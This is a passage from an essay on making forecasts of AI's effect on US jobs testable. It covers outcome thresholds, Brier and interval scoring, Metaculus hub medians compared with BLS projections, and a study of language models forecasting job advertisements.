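3. State what ageing alone would do. In the imaginary town of 1,000 adults, 595 have jobs. Suppose 700 of the adults are under 60 and 76 percent of them work, while 300 are older and 21 percent of them work. If the older group grows to 320 and those percentages stay the same, 584 people will have jobs. If only 564 do, ageing explains 11 of the 31 missing workers and something else explains the other 20.

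4. Forecast unemployment, vacancies and pay together. In the year to November 2026 the US unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent, which looks like progress toward a worker shortage. But the share of adults with jobs also fell, from 59.6 to 59.3 percent, and prices rose faster than pay. A forecaster who had predicted only the unemployment rate could have claimed a success that the other figures don't support.

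5. Give probabilities. As Lee (2026) argues in *Position*, a 10 percent chance that an occupation will contract calls for different policies from a small average decline. A single number can't show which of the two a forecaster means.

6. Add a forecast that depends on a stated AI capability. If AI progress stalls and unemployment stays low, nobody learns whether capable AI would have displaced people. The condition also has to be checkable, such as a score on a named test by a named date.

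7. Name the naive forecast to beat. From 2004 to 2014, US employment grew by 4.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Someone who assumed the same growth for the next decade would have expected 157 million jobs in 2024. The official projection of 6.5 percent growth implied 160 million, and the actual number was 170 million. The official projection missed by 10 million jobs and still beat the trend.

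8. Say in advance what would count as failure. Someone who expects mass unemployment can always say that the layoffs are still on the way, just as optimists can about new jobs. A deadline and a minimum score, written down beforehand, remove that excuse.

### Two forecasts, one question

Amodei's forecast window ends in May 2030, so April to June 2030 is a fair period for testing both forecasts. All the statistics would come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, averaged over those three months and taken from its website on September 30, 2030, when the figures for all three should be available.

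The four outcomes need boundaries that cover every possible result. In this version, the "job loss" test is met if the unemployment rate is at least 6.0 percent or the employment-population ratio for people aged 25 to 54 is at least 2 percentage points lower than in November 2026. The second condition accounts for displaced people who have stopped looking for work.

| Outcome | Job loss test | Vacancy rate | Further conditions |
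|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Met | Below 5.0% | None |
| Mismatch | Met | 5.0% or more | None |
| Shortage | Not met | 5.0% or more | Unemployment below 4.5%, and hourly pay after inflation at least 1% higher than a year earlier |
| Neither | Every other result | | |

The boundaries are judgment calls. An unemployment rate of 6.0 percent would be two points above the November 2026 rate. That rise is too large to be sampling error, though even a mild recession could cause it. The vacancy rate was 4.6 percent in October 2026, the highest since May 2024 according to Irwin, so 5.0 percent would be a clear change.

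A displacement forecaster could now write, "There is a 60 percent chance that the result for April to June 2030 will be displacement." A shortage forecaster could write, "There is a 50 percent chance that it will be a shortage." Each also has to divide the remaining probability among the other outcomes. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Forecaster | Displacement | Shortage | Mismatch | Neither |
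|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects displacement | 60% | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Expects a shortage | 5% | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| Expects neither soon | 10% | 10% | 5% | 75% |
| Naive forecast (equal chances) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Giving every outcome an equal chance is a very weak benchmark. A better one would be how often each outcome has occurred since the US vacancy survey began in December 2000.

Forecasts conditional on AI progress can show why the displacement forecaster and the skeptic disagree. The condition could be that before 2029 the research group METR reports a model with an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that would take a person a month. Suppose both forecasters think this has a 70 percent chance of happening. The displacement forecaster gives displacement a 75 percent chance if it happens and a 25 percent chance if it doesn't, which averages out to 60 percent. The skeptic's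 figures are 12 and 5 percent, which average out to about 10 percent. Since they agree about AI, their disagreement is about the economy, as it mostly was for the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey. A software test is an imperfect stand-in for office work in general, but everyone can check whether a model passed it.

### Brier scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a grade. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for weather forecasts:

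Brier score = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability − result)²

The result is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who was certain of the wrong outcome scores 2.

Suppose that in the spring of 2030 the unemployment rate is 7.1 percent and the vacancy rate is 3.6 percent, so the outcome is displacement. The displacement forecaster's score is (0.60 − 1)² + 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.20², or 0.225. If instead unemployment is 4.3 percent, vacancies are 4.7 percent and employment among people aged 25 to 54 has barely changed, the outcome is neither.

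| Forecaster | Score if the outcome is displacement | Score if the outcome is neither |
|---|---|---|
| Expects displacement | 0.225 | 1.025 |
| Expects a shortage | 1.265 | 0.765 |
| Expects neither soon | 1.385 | 0.085 |
| Naive forecast (equal chances) | 0.750 | 0.750 |

If neither displacement nor shortage happens, the displacement and shortage forecasters both score worse than someone who knew nothing, though the shortage forecaster does so only slightly. If displacement happens, the skeptic scores worst because they put 75 percent on a single wrong outcome, even though the shortage forecaster gave displacement a lower probability.

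Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60 percent chance of happening. If she says so, she will score 0.32 if it happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.48. If she says 90 percent to get attention, her expected score worsens to 0.66, and if she says 100 percent, to 0.80. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

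One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The displacement forecaster gives a 40 percent chance to the other three outcomes, so a bad score in 2030 could be bad luck. Asking the same question about several countries and dates would give better evidence, though eight quarters in the same slump are closer to one independent result than to eight.

### Scoring a range

The four outcomes don't show whether unemployment reaches 10 percent, because rates of 6.1 and 16 percent both meet the job loss test. Each forecaster therefore also gives a range that should contain the true rate 80 percent of the time, with misses equally likely above and below it.

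The score is the width of the range plus, if the result falls outside it, ten times the distance by which it missed. Lower scores are better, so a wide range counts against the forecaster. The multiplier is ten because an 80 percent range should leave a one in ten chance of a result above its top. Raising the top by one point adds one point to the score for certain and removes ten if the result lies beyond it, so it improves the expected score only while the chance of such a result is more than one in ten.

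Suppose the displacement forecaster gives a range of 5 to 14 percent unemployment and the shortage forecaster gives 3 to 5 percent. If the rate is 7.1 percent, the first scores 9, the width of the range. The second scores 23, which is the width of 2 plus 10 times the 2.1 points by which the rate fell outside the range. If the rate is 4.3 percent, the first scores 9 + 10 × 0.7, or 16, and the second scores 2.

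### The Metaculus hub

The largest public attempt to forecast AI's effect on US jobs in this way is Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which opened in April 2026. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit probability forecasts, which it combines and later scores. The tournament behind the hub has 93 questions about employment, pay, hours, graduates and the wider economy, most of them for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Five professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on at least 75 scored questions, also take part and must explain their reasoning.

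On December 6, 2026, the hub's headline medians put US employment 1 percent above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5 percent below it in 2030 and 4 percent below it in 2035. A day earlier, Metaculus' statistics page for the hub gave lower medians for 2027 and 2030 but a higher one for 2035. The two pages presumably combine the forecasts differently, so anyone who quotes "the Metaculus forecast" has to say which page it came from.

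| US employment relative to 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub headline median | +1% | −0.5% | −4% |
| Statistics page median | 0% | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| Middle half of the forecast distribution | −2.3% to +1.8% | −6.2% to +3.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| Median if real GDP grows | | −0.4% | −1.2% |
| Median if AI stalls at about its 2026 level | | +0.9% | +0.7% |
| BLS projection | | | +3.5% |

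The hub's 2035 median is 7.5 points below the BLS projection, or 5.7 points below using the figure on the statistics page. Out of 170.3 million jobs, that is a difference of about 13 million or 10 million. The two forecasts disagree less than this gap suggests. The BLS figure lies inside the middle half of the Metaculus distribution, so forecasters regard it as optimistic but ordinary. BLS also assumes full employment, which rules out most of what worries the Metaculus forecasters.

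Metaculus treats the BLS projection as a baseline for a world with little AI, and attributes most of the gap between its forecast and that projection to AI. Its own conditional forecasts support attributing only about half of the gap to AI. If AI stalls, the median for 2035 is +0.7 percent, which is 2.8 points below BLS. Forecasters may doubt that immigration will be high enough to match the official projection, or may allow for a recession that BLS excludes by assumption. Continued AI progress accounts for the other 2.9 points.

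The split is rough, though, because a world in which AI stalls would differ in other ways. Metaculus lists a fall in the value of technology assets among the reasons for lower employment in that case, and possible economic crashes as a source of extra uncertainty. On a related Metaculus question, *US employment change vs 2025 given stagnant AI funding?*, forecasters compared a halt in AI investment to the dot-com bust. If a stall would itself destroy jobs, the difference between the two forecasts understates how many jobs AI progress would displace.

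The hub has no question about vacancies or the overall unemployment rate, so its forecasts can't distinguish displacement from shortage in the economy as a whole. Its questions about particular occupations are more helpful. The median forecast for 2035 is 12 percent more registered nurses than in 2025 and 10 percent fewer software developers, while BLS expects computer and mathematical occupations as a group to grow by 7.3 percent. The median forecast for pay is a rise of 11 percent for nurses and 3 percent for all employees. These figures are presumably after inflation, since average pay rose by 3 percent in the past year alone. Rising employment and fast-rising pay for nurses, alongside job losses in offices, look more like Gudell's mismatch than a general lack of jobs or workers. But forecasters also expect software developers' pay to rise by 10 percent, so rising pay doesn't necessarily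 mean an occupation is short of workers.

The overall outlook changed little in 2026, with the median for 2035 moving from −2.2 percent in December to −2.0 percent in June. Forecasts for some occupations changed more. In Metaculus' June figures, restaurant servers went from an expected gain of 8 percent by 2035 to a loss of 2 percent, and construction workers from a gain of 5 percent to a loss of 1 percent. Forecasters may have become more impressed by robots, or the roughly 20 people who had joined each of those two questions since December may be more pessimistic.

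### What comes due first

To test competing views, a forecast needs a threshold that people disagree about, as well as a clear statistic and date. On Metaculus, the user will_aldred (2024) asked whether the US employment-population ratio would fall below 50 percent before 2027. Forecasters gave this a 0.3 percent chance in late 2025. The ratio was 59.3 percent in November 2026, so about 26 million people would have to stop working in December for the answer to be yes. Nearly everyone expects a no, so the result can't show which view is more accurate.

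Manifold's question about recent graduates is more useful. Traders gave a 70 percent chance that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 with a bachelor's degree would be higher on average in 2026 than in 2025. The answer should be known early in 2027. The question bears directly on the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers, although a general hiring slowdown could also raise unemployment in this group.

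The hub's first questions cover 2027, and their answers will mostly appear in 2028:

| Hub question for 2027 | Median forecast | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses, change since 2025 | +3.5% | +0.3% to +6.7% |
| Software developers, change since 2025 | −1.4% | −6.5% to +2.5% |
| Designers, change since 2025 | −1.6% | −5.7% to +1.9% |
| Financial specialists, change since 2025 | −0.4% | −4.7% to +3.3% |
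| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 7.9% | 6.0% to 10.1% |

The forecasts for office occupations are so close to no change that a small decline in 2027 wouldn't be evidence for either side. Only a loss of more than about 6 percent of software developers, or a clear gain, would surprise these forecasters.

An older Metaculus question, *What will be the annual US unemployment rate in 2027?* (2022), is due to be resolved in January 2028. In 2024 the median forecast from 14 people was 6.2 percent. For that forecast to be right, unemployment in 2027 would have to average more than two percentage points above its November 2026 rate.

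### Can machine learning do better?

Yong Suk Lee of the University of Notre Dame argues that predicting AI's effect on work should be a core problem for machine learning researchers as well as economists. Machine learning researchers already study how predictions fail when conditions change, which they call distribution shift. Economists estimate their models from past data, and those estimates may stop holding if AI changes what an occupation consists of. Lee concedes that machine learning methods also learn from past data. Neither discipline has data on an economy in which AI can do most tasks, so better methods will probably help more with forecasts for the next two or three years than for 2035.

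His proposals for scoring are more convincing. He wants researchers to grade forecasts repeatedly, at different horizons and for separate occupations, regions and groups of workers. He also suggests public competitions in which labor specialists choose the questions and everyone forecasts from the same data. Image recognition advanced quickly after researchers began competing on ImageNet, a shared collection of labeled pictures, but each round of a jobs contest would take years to produce results.

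A first test of language models as labor forecasters shows why such tests need a naive forecast for comparison. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) gave three models the number of job advertisements on Indeed in 55 sectors from 2020 to 2023, then asked them to forecast the numbers for 2024 and 2025. The naive forecast was a moving average, which predicts that each future value will equal the mean of the last three.

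| Average squared error (lower is better) | Moving average | Best language model result |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly forecasts | 526 | 1,206 |
| Yearly forecasts | 1,525 | 656 |

The moving average was more accurate than every model on quarterly data but much less accurate than the models on yearly data, probably because the three years it averaged included the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which made the average far too high by 2024. A benchmark that repeated the previous year's figure might have done better and narrowed the models' lead. Forecasters should therefore compare their forecasts with more than one naive forecast.

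Osborn and colleagues also found that the wording of the request greatly affected accuracy. When they asked for growth multipliers instead of levels, errors compounded, and some squared errors were 30 digits long. On a second set of data, the models did better on a period that overlapped with their training, probably because they had already seen some of the answers. A fair test has to use results published after a model's training ended. All three models date from 2024, and AI systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters on a general test, so the quarterly result is weak evidence about current models.

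### Objections

Some economists think that long-range labor forecasts are pointless because wages and prices will adjust without them. Lee replies that firms deciding whether to buy AI and workers deciding whether to retrain have to guess at the future anyway, and that the alternative to careful forecasts is sensational ones. That seems a good reason to make forecasts, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate.

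The long wait is a more serious problem. Metaculus won't award its largest prize, $20,000, until 2036, and few people will work hard on a forecast for a reward ten years away. The advice will also come too late for today's students. Interim indicators help if forecasters say beforehand what they expect each one to show. The table gives plausible expectations for the end of 2028.

| Indicator | Latest figure | If displacement is coming | If a shortage is coming |
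|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US workers who use AI daily | 15% (May 2026) | Rises fast | Rises fast if AI is the cause, as Bezos expects |
| Employment gap for workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | 19% (June 2026) | Widens and spreads to older workers | Narrows as firms compete for staff |
| Vacancy rate in finance and insurance | 4.2% (September 2026) | Falls before layoffs rise | Rises |
| Pay for hands-on work compared with office work | Little difference in growth so far | Little change | Rises |

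The share of workers who use AI daily can't distinguish Amodei's forecast from Bezos's, but it can distinguish both from the forecast of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption. The median Metaculus forecast is that 52 percent of workers will use AI daily by 2030.

Occupation codes change too. If the government splits "software developers" into two groups in 2028, a forecast made in 2026 may have no matching figure. Metaculus promises to convert later figures back to the 2025 classification, but conversions are approximate. BLS also advises caution in using its occupational survey to measure trends. Broad groups are safer because a worker whose job title changes usually stays within the same broad group.

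A forecast can also fail because a government believes it, for example if the government reads that 10 percent of people will be out of work and creates millions of public jobs. A forecaster can deal with this by listing in advance the policies that would void the forecast, such as a public jobs program for more than 1 percent of the labor force. The list has to be short, or the forecast becomes as hard to disprove as the one the automation commission made in 1966.

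The hardest objection is that even a correct forecast doesn't show that AI was the cause. A financial crisis in 2029 could produce the "displacement" outcome without AI. The conditional forecasts reduce this problem but don't solve it, because a world with capable AI may also have an investment bubble. Adding a question comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI, using a government survey, would help, since a general slump should affect both. But the more exposed occupations sometimes fell behind before ChatGPT existed, so the question should be whether the gap grows faster than it did from 2016 to 2019.
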